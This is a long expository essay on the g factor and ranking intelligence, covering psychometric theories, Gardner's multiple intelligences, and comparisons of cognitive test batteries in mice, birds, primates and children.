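The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which many modern IQ tests follow, combines this scheme with an older one by Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn. They had separated fluid ability, used to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, the knowledge and skills a person has already learned. Horn accepted the broad abilities but never a general factor above them. However, *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with Spearman's general intelligence at the top.

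The hierarchy already includes several dimensions of intelligence, and some of them change differently with age. Fluid reasoning usually declines from early adulthood, while vocabulary often keeps growing into late middle age. A typical 25-year-old will therefore do better than a typical 60-year-old on unfamiliar puzzles but worse on word knowledge. IQ scores don't show this difference because they compare people only with others of their own age. Researchers still disagree about how much is lost by using only the top of the hierarchy.

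### What could cause the correlations

According to Science News' *Essence of g*, Spearman had difficulty defining what g measured but believed that it tapped "mental energy". Later candidates for a single cause of g include the speed of information processing, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that many of these play a large part in intelligence, but that researchers don't generally accept any of them as the single cause.

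A single cause, g, could explain the correlations in the ten-test example. If each person has some amount of g, every test correlates with it at 0.55, and everything else that affects the scores is independent, then all the tests correlate with each other at 0.3. This is a good explanation, but at least two others produce exactly the same table of correlations without a general cause.

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that test scores could show a general factor even if no general ability exists. Suppose the mind has 100 independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and a test score is the total strength of the 30 bonds that the test uses. Two tests that draw their bonds at random will share 9 on average. Their correlation is the shared fraction, 9 out of 30, or 0.3. A general factor would appear in the statistics because people who have strong bonds for one test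 would use some of the same bonds on the next.

Thomson's theory never won many followers. Van der Maas and colleagues recount that critics pointed out that some very narrow tests load heavily on g, though under the theory a test that uses few bonds should overlap little with the others. Repeating digits forwards looks like nearly the same task as repeating them backwards, but the two correlate only modestly, while tests of scanning a picture and scanning one's memory correlate highly. Brain damage also sometimes destroys one specific ability, but if every ability used a large random sample of the same bonds, other abilities should suffer too.

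van der Maas and colleagues propose a different mechanism, mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. They compare the mind to a lake. If lakes with clean water also tended to have more fish and more kinds of plant, a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality, but a biologist wouldn't need to look for a substance called lake quality. Clean water helps the plants, the plants shelter the fish, and so on. In the same way, a better short-term memory helps a child to develop good strategies, and good strategies make her memory more efficient.

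Their model borrows its equations from the study of animal populations. Each ability grows quickly at first, then levels off when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the final level of one ability, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the amount of support it gets from each unit of another ability. Suppose two children have strategies that would level off at 5 alone. The first child's memory limit is 10, the second's is 5, and the support in each direction is 0.2. The first child ends up with 11.5 for memory and 7.3 for strategies, and the second with 6.25 for both. The first child's strategies end up better only because her better memory gives them more support.

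Ten abilities need to support one another only slightly for their levels to become correlated. If people's limits on the ten are independent and vary equally, a support of 0.06 between every pair makes all the final levels correlate at about 0.3. The abilities are unrelated in infancy and become correlated as they develop, which could help explain why early childhood tests predict later intelligence poorly.

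In *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway returned to Thomson's idea but changed what the tests sample. They proposed that any test draws on some general processes of attention and control, such as keeping track of a goal or ignoring a distraction, as well as on processes specific to its subject matter. A person with an excellent spatial imagination may still fail a rotation puzzle if she loses track of which shapes she has checked. Burgoyne et al. (2022) explain that this produces the clusters in Carroll's hierarchy because all tests overlap in the general processes, but only tests of the same broad ability also overlap in the specific ones.

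Correlations alone can't decide between these theories, because other mechanisms would produce the same pattern we would expect if g were a real quantity. Experiments can provide stronger evidence, for instance by testing whether improving one ability speeds up the growth of another, as mutualism predicts. For now, it seems safest to treat g as a well-established summary whose causes are unsettled and quite possibly mixed.

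The explanation matters for ranking because it affects the choice of weights. If g is one real quantity, each test should be weighted by how accurately it measures g, and a better battery will get closer to the true order of people. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that IQ is an index of several specific abilities and doesn't reflect a single general one. A consumer price index is also useful, but it doesn't cause prices to rise, and a different basket of goods gives a different figure. An IQ index can still rank people, but the ranking depends on which tests and weights are chosen.

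### Differences between people

Even if the single-cause theory is right, g describes how people differ, not what a person needs in order to think. If a country contained only clones with identical abilities, their test scores would differ only by luck. Scores on different tests would not correlate, so no general factor would appear, even though each clone could reason, remember and talk as well as anyone. Learning a first language may be the most impressive thing a human mind does, but nearly everyone does it, so the ability adds almost nothing to g.

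In discussing their measure of generality, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that the g factor describes a sample of people and doesn't measure how general any one of them is. A single nutcracker or chess machine can't have a general factor, because correlations between scores have to be calculated across several individuals.

Correlations across people are also weak evidence about changes within one person. Taller people are heavier on average, but someone who loses ten kilos doesn't get shorter. Similarly, a student may greatly improve her vocabulary without getting better at mental rotation. Psychologists have long studied general mechanisms of thought and differences between individuals in separate fields. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) hope to unite these fields with models that cover both.

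### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner rejected the idea of a single general intelligence in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He now lists eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (recognising kinds of plants, animals and other natural things).

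Gardner's case for separate intelligences is stronger than critics sometimes allow, because he started from evidence other than test scores. He looked for abilities that brain damage can destroy or spare separately, that prodigies have in isolation, and that have their own course of development and a plausible evolutionary history. The Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin, for example, lost much of his ability to speak and understand speech after a stroke, but he went on composing and completed a symphony. Gardner could also object that people take ordinary tests at a desk, working with words and symbols, so the correlations between scores may show only how narrow the tests are.

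Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tried to answer that objection in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. They found a large general factor. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on it, and the musical and bodily tests less so. Gardner replied that the tests still relied too much on language and logic. That is a fair complaint about some of them, but he has not produced a better set of tests that shows the intelligences to be unrelated.

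This evidence counts heavily against eight independent intelligences, but much less against the claim that the mind has eight or more distinct parts. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, distinguish how a mind is built from how minds differ from one another. A car's brakes and engine are separate systems, and one can fail while the other works. Across all cars, though, good brakes probably go with good engines, because newer and better-maintained cars have both. Similarly, Shebalin's stroke shows that one person's speech can be damaged while their musical ability survives, but test results show that most abilities on Gardner's list tend to go together in a population.

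Music and bodily skill remain the best examples of dimensions that g mostly does not account for. Some psychologists prefer to call them talents rather than intelligences. Under the working definition of intelligence, they need to justify that choice, because composing a fugue uses a great deal of information.

### Test batteries for other animals

Laboratory mice also seem to show the manifold, which suggests that it doesn't come only from schooling or habits of test-taking. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reviews several experiments in which Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave mice five learning tasks. Scores on all the tasks correlated positively, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 per cent of the variance, close to the figures for people.

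The similarity may be partly due to the choice of tasks. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) object in *A Modular Mind* that the tasks in supposedly diverse mouse batteries are basically all spatial. A human battery made up of ten kinds of maze would also produce a strong general factor. Another experiment tested 60 mice on six cognitive measures, and the tasks split into three separate groups.

Banerjee and colleagues gave 22 captive cotton-top tamarins, a kind of monkey, a wider range of tasks. The 11 tasks included reaching around a transparent barrier, telling quantities apart and getting food out of a puzzle. In one task, a monkey found cereal behind barrier A five times, then watched the experimenter put it behind barrier B and had to resist going back to A. Every task loaded positively on a general factor, but the loadings ran only from 0.25 to 0.54, so the factor accounted for between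 6 and 29 per cent of the variance in each task. Estimates of the monkeys' general ability correctly ordered 64.5 per cent of the pairs that didn't tie. Only 2.4 per cent of 10,000 simulations with unrelated scores did better.

Amici and colleagues found even less basis for ranking individuals. They reanalysed results from 99 animals of seven primate species, from long-tailed macaques to chimpanzees, on 17 tasks that tested memory, self-control, tracking hidden food and choosing the cloth or string attached to a reward. Lasting differences between individuals of the same species, both overall and in particular kinds of task, accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variance. Differences between species accounted for more, and 66 per cent was error. Many tasks had only one to three trials per animal, so an able animal had few chances to stand out. These tests couldn't rank individuals, but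 the individuals may still have differed more than the results suggest.

In birds, whether a general factor appears can depend on whether the set of tests includes a social task. In an earlier study of wild Western Australian magpies, a single component explained 64.6 per cent of the variance across four physical tasks. For *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) tested magpies from the same population on three physical tasks and one social task. In the social task, the bird had to remember where it had seen a person hide cheese. Among the 36 birds that finished all four tasks, the first component explained 41 per cent of the variance. The social task loaded weakly on that component and dominated a second, which explained another 25 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that, with only one social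 task, they cannot tell whether it differed from the others because it was social.

Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons on learning pairs of pictures, adapting when the rewarded colour changed, remembering a colour over a delay, and reacting quickly. The correlations were not all positive. Halfway through training, birds with quicker reactions tended to do worse on one memory measure, with a correlation of −0.49. Two components explained 36 and 32 per cent of the variance. Flaim and Blaisdell then left out reaction time, because they couldn't separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. All the remaining tasks loaded positively on the first component, and they concluded that pigeons have something similar to g. This is weak evidence for a general factor, though, because the factor appeared only after they removed a test that had correlated negatively with another.

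van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, show how much can depend on such choices. They raised 200 pheasant chicks under identical conditions, and 31 of them completed all nine tasks in the battery. Taken together, the nine tasks gave no general factor stronger than chance would produce. The researchers then tried every possible set of six tasks. Of the 84 sets, 14 gave a statistically significant factor, explaining between 28 and 36 per cent of the variance. A team that had happened to choose one of those 14 could have reported a general intelligence in pheasants, with figures much like those for robins or mice.

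### Reading the percentages

Researchers often compare an animal result with a human one by putting the two percentages side by side, but the same percentage means less in a shorter battery. With four unrelated tests, the first component explains at least 25 per cent of the variance, and with ten it can explain as little as 10. The formula for the ten-test example also works in reverse. The average correlation between the tests can't be higher than

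(share explained × number of tests − 1) ÷ (number of tests − 1)

The table applies it to several test batteries. The human figures are quoted by Blackburn and colleagues and by Flaim and Blaisdell, and the robin figures come from *Wild psychometrics*, a study of wild birds in New Zealand.

| Battery | Individuals | Measures | Share explained by first component | Highest possible average correlation |
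|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human IQ tests | Many large samples | 11–17 | 40–50% | 0.34–0.47 |
| Mice | Several experiments | 5 | 38–43% | 0.23–0.29 |
| Robins | 20 | 6 | 34% | 0.21 |
| Magpies, with a social task | 36 | 4 | 41% | 0.22 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 22, of which 15 took every test | 4 | 44–45% | 0.25–0.27 |

The shares look much the same across species, but the correlations behind them are weaker in animals than in people. The largest review, *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020), combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures and found an average of 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). At that correlation, two tests put a random pair of animals in the same order about 56 per cent of the time. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in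 animals, and warn that methods that reduce many scores to a few components can give spurious results when researchers misapply them.

A single study with a small sample can easily overestimate or underestimate how strongly abilities are correlated. A correlation of 0.2 measured on 22 animals is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.57. Principal component analysis also exaggerates the size of the first component in small samples, because it selects the combination of scores that varies most, and some of that variation is due to chance.

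Low repeatability has the opposite effect, lowering the correlations between tasks. An animal that is hungry one morning and distracted the next will get different scores on the same task, which limits how closely those scores can correlate with scores on any other task. Suppose repeated scores on each task correlate at only 0.4. Two tasks that measured exactly the same ability would then also correlate at only 0.4, and an observed correlation of 0.185 would point to a true one of about 0.46, similar to the human figure. Whether this correction is realistic depends on the task. Blackburn and colleagues cite an earlier finding that spatial memory scores in their magpies are not repeatable over the long term. In van Horik and colleagues' pheasants, two colour-learning tasks that differed only in the colours correlated at −0.07. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues found no clear pattern of correlation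 among several animal tests that are all supposed to measure self-control.

If animals' scores on two versions of the same task don't correlate, then the lack of correlation between those scores and scores on a third task is not evidence of either separate abilities or a general ability.

Positive correlations can also arise without a general ability. A bold or hungry animal may do well on every task that offers food, and a sick one may do badly on all of them. Blackburn and colleagues checked for this and found that body mass, foraging effort and readiness to approach the task didn't predict the magpies' scores. Most of the other explanations that mutualism and sampling offer for people also apply to animals, as Arden and Zietsch (2017) indicate in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure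 of canine cognition* rightly describes the common factor in dogs' scores as only a statistical construct until other evidence validates it.

Animals may have a general factor about as strong as the human one that looks weaker because the tests are poor, or a much weaker factor that looks stronger because the tasks are similar. The evidence is compatible with both. Larger samples and repeated testing with several tasks for each ability could distinguish between these possibilities. Until then, ranking individual magpies or pigeons by general intelligence is mostly guesswork, though ranking them by one well-measured ability can be sound.

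### How much a ranking of people leaves out

The single-scale view fits people much better. If the first component of an IQ battery explains 40 to 50 per cent of the variance, then for two people chosen at random, the one with the higher overall score will also do better on a typical test in the battery 72 to 75 per cent of the time. That figure is much higher when their overall scores are far apart. A school can reasonably start from such a score to find the children most likely to need extra help with most subjects.

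But by the same figures, the overall score puts two people in the wrong order on a typical test about one time in four. Few people dominate one another as Cleo dominated Ana and Ben in their school marks. In the example with ten tests that all correlate at 0.3, one member of a random pair beats the other on all ten only about 7 per cent of the time. That rises to about 16 per cent at a correlation of 0.46, near the top of the range that the human figures allow. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 0.2 per cent, so the positive manifold makes dominance far more common. Even at 0.46, though, each person wins on at least one test in about five pairs out of six.

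When one person outscores another on some tests, some of those wins are luck and would disappear if both people took the tests again. Others reflect lasting differences. For example, a poor speller may be able to picture a machine from its plans, while a fine writer gets lost in a car park. Two such people can have the same overall score, and the correlation between spelling and mental rotation in the population doesn't determine how much each ability should count.

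## Comparing one species with another

A general factor describes differences within one species, so it does not place that species above or below any other. Suppose two species of monkey take a memory test and a tool test. Species A averages 70 for memory and 40 for tools, and species B averages 40 for memory and 70 for tools. Within each species, monkeys that score 10 points above the species average on one test tend to score 5 points above it on the other. A psychologist who studied either species alone would therefore find a general factor and could rank individuals by it. The factor wouldn't help her rank the two species, because each is 30 points ahead on a different test.

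Conversely, scores on different tests may be unrelated within every species, even though species that average higher on one test also average higher on the others. Researchers could then easily rank the species by general ability, but not the individual monkeys within one. So even if Flaim and Blaisdell are right that pigeons have something like g, that doesn't show whether pigeons rank above or below magpies. To rank species, researchers have to compare several of them directly.

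### Degree or kind

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". The psychologist Derek Penn, in *why are we so odd?!* (2011), quotes a passage in which Darwin also calls this difference enormous and says that it would still be immense if people had improved apes as much as they improved wolves by turning them into dogs.

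Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin was wrong to claim that human and animal minds differ only in degree and not in kind. Many animals can learn that two things look alike. On this account, only humans can also compare one relation with another when the things related look nothing alike. Even a preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

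Psychologists use a matching task to test whether animals can recognize sameness and difference. An animal that sees two identical objects, AA, must choose BB over CD. When it sees two different objects, EF, it must choose GH over JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of the task. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness, by picking the display that is about as varied as the one it was shown.

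Their best evidence comes from an experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues, who trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. One measure of variety is entropy, which is log₂ n bits for n different icons. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and identical icons have 0 however many there are. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons also did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but they fell to chance when the icons differed. An animal that judged variety would behave this way, because 1 bit is harder to tell from 0 than 4 bits are.

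That is good evidence about how two baboons solved one task. Penn and colleagues argue for a much broader discontinuity between human and animal minds, one that affects reasoning about space, causes, other minds and nearly everything else. Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, says that most of the published replies vigorously opposed this view and that several cited flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds.

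Other replies accept the gap but explain it differently. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the gap to extinction. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, the series from ape to human might look gradual. The same reply calls it premature to trace everything to one trait. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals may lack the experiences that prepare children for such tasks. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, suggests that external symbol systems may produce the gap. If so, people owe part of their advantage to words and notations that earlier people invented.

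Wasserman's suggestion has since gained some support. In 2015 he and colleagues in Moscow trained two hooded crows to match single items by colour, shape or number. The crows then passed the matching task with pairs, without training on it. Penn could answer that they could still have solved it by judging variety alone. A 2025 result is harder to explain that way. Philipp Schmidbauer and colleagues trained two carrion crows to peck the odd one out of six shapes, then showed them four-sided figures. The crows found the odd figure more easily when the other five were regular, like squares, than when they were irregular. People show the same effect, but baboons in an earlier experiment did not. The researchers who tested the baboons had proposed that a feel for geometric regularity was distinctively human.

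The dispute over "kind" is also partly about wording. Penn and colleagues themselves describe the break as a difference in the degree to which minds approximate a physical symbol system, one that builds and transforms structures of symbols by rules, as a computer does. Christina Elmore of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute separates Darwin's claim that human and animal minds are continuous from his claim that natural selection couldn't have produced the human mind if they weren't. Penn and colleagues reject only the first claim.

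A difference in kind would not by itself rule out a ranking. If humans had every ability that other animals have, at least as well developed, and could also reason about relations, they would rank above the rest, as the higher links did in the medieval chain of being. An animal that beats people at something would rule out that ranking. Some arguments about superintelligent AI also use the gap between humans and chimpanzees, but they require a claim about its size as well as its existence.

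### What a failed test can mean

In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) reports that he surveyed experiments on vertebrates and found no demonstrated difference in intellect between any two non-human species. He attributes human superiority to a device for acquiring language that only humans have.

Experiments with goldfish illustrate how he reached this conclusion. Rats that have been running down an alley for 256 food pellets slow down when they suddenly get only 16, and become slower than rats that have had 16 all along. Goldfish that have been swimming for 40 worms do not slow down when they suddenly get 4. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman concluded that rats form expectations, and so can be disappointed, while fish only connect stimuli with responses.

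Bitterman himself later showed that goldfish do connect one stimulus with another. After they had seen, for example, a horizontal line on red and a vertical line on green, what they then learned about the colours affected how fast they learned about the lines. And rats don't always react to a smaller reward. When the reward changes from strong to weak sugar water, their bar pressing changes but their running speed doesn't show the effect. An experimenter who had tested only running for sugar water might have concluded that rats can't react to a reduced reward.

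Macphail calls such influences contextual variables. They include hunger, eyesight, the type of reward and whether the animal has hands. Nobody can make a rat and a fish equally hungry, because there is no common unit of hunger. Experimenters can instead test each species at many levels of hunger, and with many rewards, to see whether a failure persists, but this takes so long that they have rarely done it. Macphail concluded that a single failure by a new species proves very little, and that much of the history of his field consists of animals succeeding at tasks they were once thought unable to do.

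Macphail was right about single failures, but it doesn't follow that all species are equally intelligent. A survey can fail to find differences because there are none or because the experiments were too weak to detect them. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, complains that Macphail would accept a difference only after experimenters had consistently reported failures, though journals seldom publish them.

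Macphail's idea of intelligence also excludes much of the evidence against his hypothesis. He imagines two bird species that perform equally in every laboratory test, although only one can learn songs. He would conclude that song learning is irrelevant to general capacity and that the two species are equally intelligent. By that reasoning, a nutcracker's memory for its seeds would count in its favour only if it helped with other problems. Someone who thinks intelligence has several dimensions can accept Macphail's hypothesis about general capacity and still say that the nutcracker is ahead on one of them.

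Later reviewers have mostly rejected the strict version. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) uses research on birds to argue that intelligence does vary across species. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) accepts half of the hypothesis. It finds no differences of kind among non-human vertebrates, but it finds differences of degree, mainly in how much experimenters must adapt a test before an animal succeeds. This proposal is attractive because it treats the need to adapt tests as data, whereas Macphail treated it as a nuisance. If pigeons learn a rule with almost any apparatus and another species learns it only with one carefully designed for that species, the pigeons' learning is more flexible.

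Another way to avoid this difficulty is to compare close relatives, which have much the same eyes, hands and appetites. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, gave problems to Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in similar zoo conditions. The Sumatrans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved the problems better. They were also more cautious and less rough with the apparatus, so temperament may account for some of the difference.

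### Two rankings of primates

The best attempt to rank many species by experiment is *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, a meta-analysis by Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006). They collected published tests of monkeys, apes and prosimians (the group that includes lemurs and lorises). The data covered 24 genera, which are groups of closely related species, such as the macaques. The tests used 30 procedures, covering nine kinds of problem. In one kind, the animal had to work out which of several crossing strings led to food. In another, it learned that one of two objects hid a reward, then had to change its choice when the experimenter switched the reward to the other.

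Deaner and colleagues used only the order in which genera finished in each procedure. Their statistical model explains an animal group's result as

result = overall ability + advantage at this kind of problem + error

The middle term, for special advantages, was negligible, which suggests that primates don't have strongly specialised minds. With overall ability alone, the model put 194 of 229 pairs of results (85 per cent) in the right order, and adding the special advantages didn't improve that figure. Great apes came out ahead of every other group, with a probability of at least 99.6 per cent in each comparison.

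This design answers Macphail's objection better than any single experiment could. A difference in eyesight or hunger might explain why chimpanzees beat macaques at one task, but to explain the overall result it would have to favour them in many unrelated tasks. Nearly all the animals first learned to uncover the food in several kinds of problem, and differences appeared only when the problem became harder. Deaner and colleagues concede that every procedure depended on vision and none was social.

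The 85 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks. The model had already used those 229 results to estimate the abilities, so it would have got more than half of them right even if the results had been random. For example, one genus of leaf monkeys appears in only one procedure, which makes its place easy to fit. Deaner and colleagues also left out procedures that showed no differences between genera. Amici and colleagues later reported the figure as 85 per cent of the variance, a much stronger claim than 85 per cent of the orderings.

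Many of the samples were tiny. In one test of memory over a delay, the orangutan genus ranked first based on a single animal. Two guenons (African monkeys) came second of five genera at moving food along a bent wire, but two guenons, probably the same ones, came last of six at picking out the odd object. The gap could reflect a real difference between guenons' abilities or just how those animals happened to perform. Special abilities are easy to miss when modelling data like these, and Deaner and colleagues expected later studies to find some.

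In their reanalysis of seven primate species, Amici and colleagues found that a species' overall standing accounted for 17 per cent of the variance, and its particular strengths and weaknesses in areas such as memory and self-control accounted for another 17 per cent. They had assigned the tasks to these categories in advance, and a check suggested that a few were in the wrong category, so the exact split is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a species' particular strengths and weaknesses matter about as much as its average performance.

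*The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) compares primate species using published reports of their behaviour instead of laboratory tests. The researchers searched more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of research and counted reports of five kinds of behaviour: inventing new solutions, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving other animals. Because more is written about chimpanzees than about lorises, they corrected the counts for the number of publications on each species.

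Across the 62 species, all five measures rose and fell together, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.74. One component accounted for 65 per cent of the variance, more than the first component does in a typical human IQ battery. But species averages tend to correlate more strongly than individual scores, because averaging removes much of the chance variation. Related species also resemble each other because of shared ancestry, so they aren't fully independent cases. When Reader and colleagues allowed for ancestry, the component's share fell to 53 per cent. They also repeated the main analysis without the great apes, in case observers were more likely to see cleverness in animals like us, and got equivalent results.

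Their scores also agree fairly well with Deaner's laboratory results, with a correlation of about 0.6 across the 18 cases in both sets. At that correlation, the two methods would put a random pair in the same order about 70 per cent of the time. Two such different methods would be very unlikely to agree this well if neither measured anything real about the animals.

The scores do not fit Romanes's ladder, because high scores appear separately in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. The capuchin lineage split from that of the other three some 40 million years ago. On average, apes scored far above the rest, but the differences among prosimians and the two large groups of monkeys were not significant. Reader and colleagues warn against equating their factor with human g, because theirs describes differences between species. Their factor also doesn't cover memory for places, where a specialised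 species would be most likely to break the pattern.

### Brain size and the transparent tube

If abilities go together across species, brain size might explain why. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals of 36 species, far more than any earlier experiment of the kind, on two tasks of self-control. In the first, which the tamarins had also faced, the animal had to avoid going back to the old hiding place once the food had moved. In the second, it learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the end again rather than reach straight for the visible food and bump into the side. The absolute size of a species' brain was the best predictor of its score, considerably better than brain size relative to the body.

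Birds soon proved to be exceptions to this simple result. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that crows and their relatives did about as well on the cylinder task as chimpanzees, although a raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, great tits, whose brains weigh about one gram, succeeded in roughly four trials out of five. Bird brains pack neurons much more densely than most mammal brains, so neuron count might predict performance better than brain volume, but it would probably not explain the great tit's success.

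The parrots' results raise doubts about the test itself. Parrots are among the best animals at turning down a small reward now for a better one later, yet they did worse than crows on the cylinder task. One report on the problem is titled *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* Amici and colleagues call transparent plastic a notorious source of confusion for several species. An animal that has never encountered a transparent barrier may fail because it doesn't know the barrier is there.

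*The comparative science of “self-control”* objects that holding back a movement is only one part of self-control, and that MacLean's two tasks give no insight into how the rest evolved. That seems fair, because an animal has to compare two outcomes to wait for a better reward, but not to walk round a tube.

A 2025 reanalysis of MacLean's data, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, finds an even narrower result. In the task with the moved food, only monkeys and apes scored above chance. Brain size predicted scores within that group but had no significant relation to them in other mammals (p = 0.71). The reanalysis concludes that only monkeys and apes can hold back an impulse of this kind. But its evidence about birds comes from three species and about rodents from one, so it is a better reason to doubt the general law about brain size than to deny self-control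 to every other animal.

Apes don't consistently outperform monkeys either. When Amici, Aureli and Call (2008) gave seven primate species five tests of self-control, spider monkeys did as well as chimpanzees and better than gorillas. Spider monkeys had also ranked above gorillas in Deaner's meta-analysis. In *Monkeys and Apes*, Amici, Aureli and Call (2010) tested the same seven species on three other skills. Apes were better at following food hidden under moving cups. Differences in remembering where food was and in choosing the cloth with food on it matched social life more closely than ancestry. Species whose groups often split up and merge again tended to do better.

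### Children, apes and ravens

Esther Herrmann and colleagues designed the best-known test of whether species have different profiles of abilities. In 2007 they gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included finding hidden rewards, judging which of two amounts was larger and choosing a working tool. In the social tasks, the subject had to copy a demonstrated solution, follow someone's gaze or use a pointing gesture to find a reward.

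| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 33–36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33–36% |

Children were level with chimpanzees in one column and scored about twice as high in the other. If they were simply more intelligent in general, they should have been ahead in both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills later help children surpass apes in everything else.

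Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the social tests weren't equivalent. Humans tested both the children and the apes, so only the children dealt with their own species, and they also had a parent beside them. Nobody has tested whether toddlers would read a chimpanzee's gestures. The set-up therefore probably explains some of the gap in social scores. The physical scores are safer to compare because the demonstrator matters less, but they don't show that chimpanzees and humans are equal at physical problems. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development still to come.

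*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to eight hand-raised ravens, using an adapted version of the battery. At four months old, they already performed much like the adult apes in most areas, but worse at spatial tasks. Eight birds raised by people are not a good sample of all ravens. But ravens and apes last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so the similarity is hard to reconcile with a single ranking that puts birds well below apes.

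### Places and numerals

Clark's nutcracker is a clearer example of different profiles, because researchers have compared it with close relatives. In 1995 Deborah Olson and colleagues tested nutcrackers and three species of jay with lights on a screen. The birds had to remember where a light had appeared in one version of the test, and its colour in the other. The nutcrackers, which depend most on stored seeds in the wild, were clearly best at remembering places but had no such lead in remembering colours.

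If one species beats another on one task but loses or only ties on a second, that is stronger evidence of a difference in a particular ability than a win on a single task. If the nutcrackers had won only because they were hungrier or calmer, they should have won on the colour task too. Macphail could still argue that they attend more to location, and that attention differs from memory. In 2001 he and Johan Bolhuis pointed out that food-storing birds as a group do not consistently beat other birds in tests of spatial memory. This weakens any general rule linking food storing to spatial memory, but not the comparison between nutcrackers and jays. How useful such a memory is to a bird depends on where it lives.

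The most famous claim that an animal beats people at a mental task concerns a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, at Kyoto University, showed him five numerals scattered over a touchscreen. White squares then covered the numerals, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and university students both got about 80 per cent of the trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to scan the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed near 80.

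But Ayumu had practised for a long time and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns showed that two people could match his accuracy at 210 milliseconds after enough practice, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported similar results the next year. The students had failed for the kind of reason that Macphail kept finding when goldfish failed. Ayumu's performance therefore does not prove that chimpanzees have better memories than people. It is still remarkable that a chimpanzee can equal trained adults, and anyone who ranked apes with fifteen-month-old children, as Romanes did, would not have predicted it.

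Pigeons have a better claim to beat people at something that human intelligence tests measure. In 1982 Valerie Hollard and Juan Delius showed pigeons and people a shape, then had them pick the match from the same shape and its mirror image, shown at various angles. People took longer and made more mistakes as the angle grew, as if they were turning the shape in their heads. The angle made no difference to the pigeons. Pigeons looking down from the air see things at every angle, which may be why they don't need to rotate them.

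### Where the order runs out

The evidence supports some broad comparisons. Great apes do better than lemurs and lorises in the laboratory, and observers have reported more varied inventions, tools and tricks from them in the wild. Adult humans do better than any other species at such a wide range of tasks that they would still rank first under most weightings, despite the pigeon's advantage with rotated shapes. Neither comparison requires one species to do better at every task, and both would still hold if a few tasks were dropped or the weights changed moderately.

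The data are too weak to rank much of the rest of the list. Deaner's model gives lesser apes (the gibbons) a 49 per cent chance of being better than the monkeys of Africa and Asia, which is effectively a tie. Those monkeys have a 79 per cent chance of being better than the monkeys of the Americas, well short of the usual standard for a finding. Testing more animals would settle some of these cases. In 2022 the ManyPrimates collaboration tested the short-term memory of 421 animals from 41 primate species and found that closely related species had similar scores, so there are stable differences to measure, at least on single abilities.

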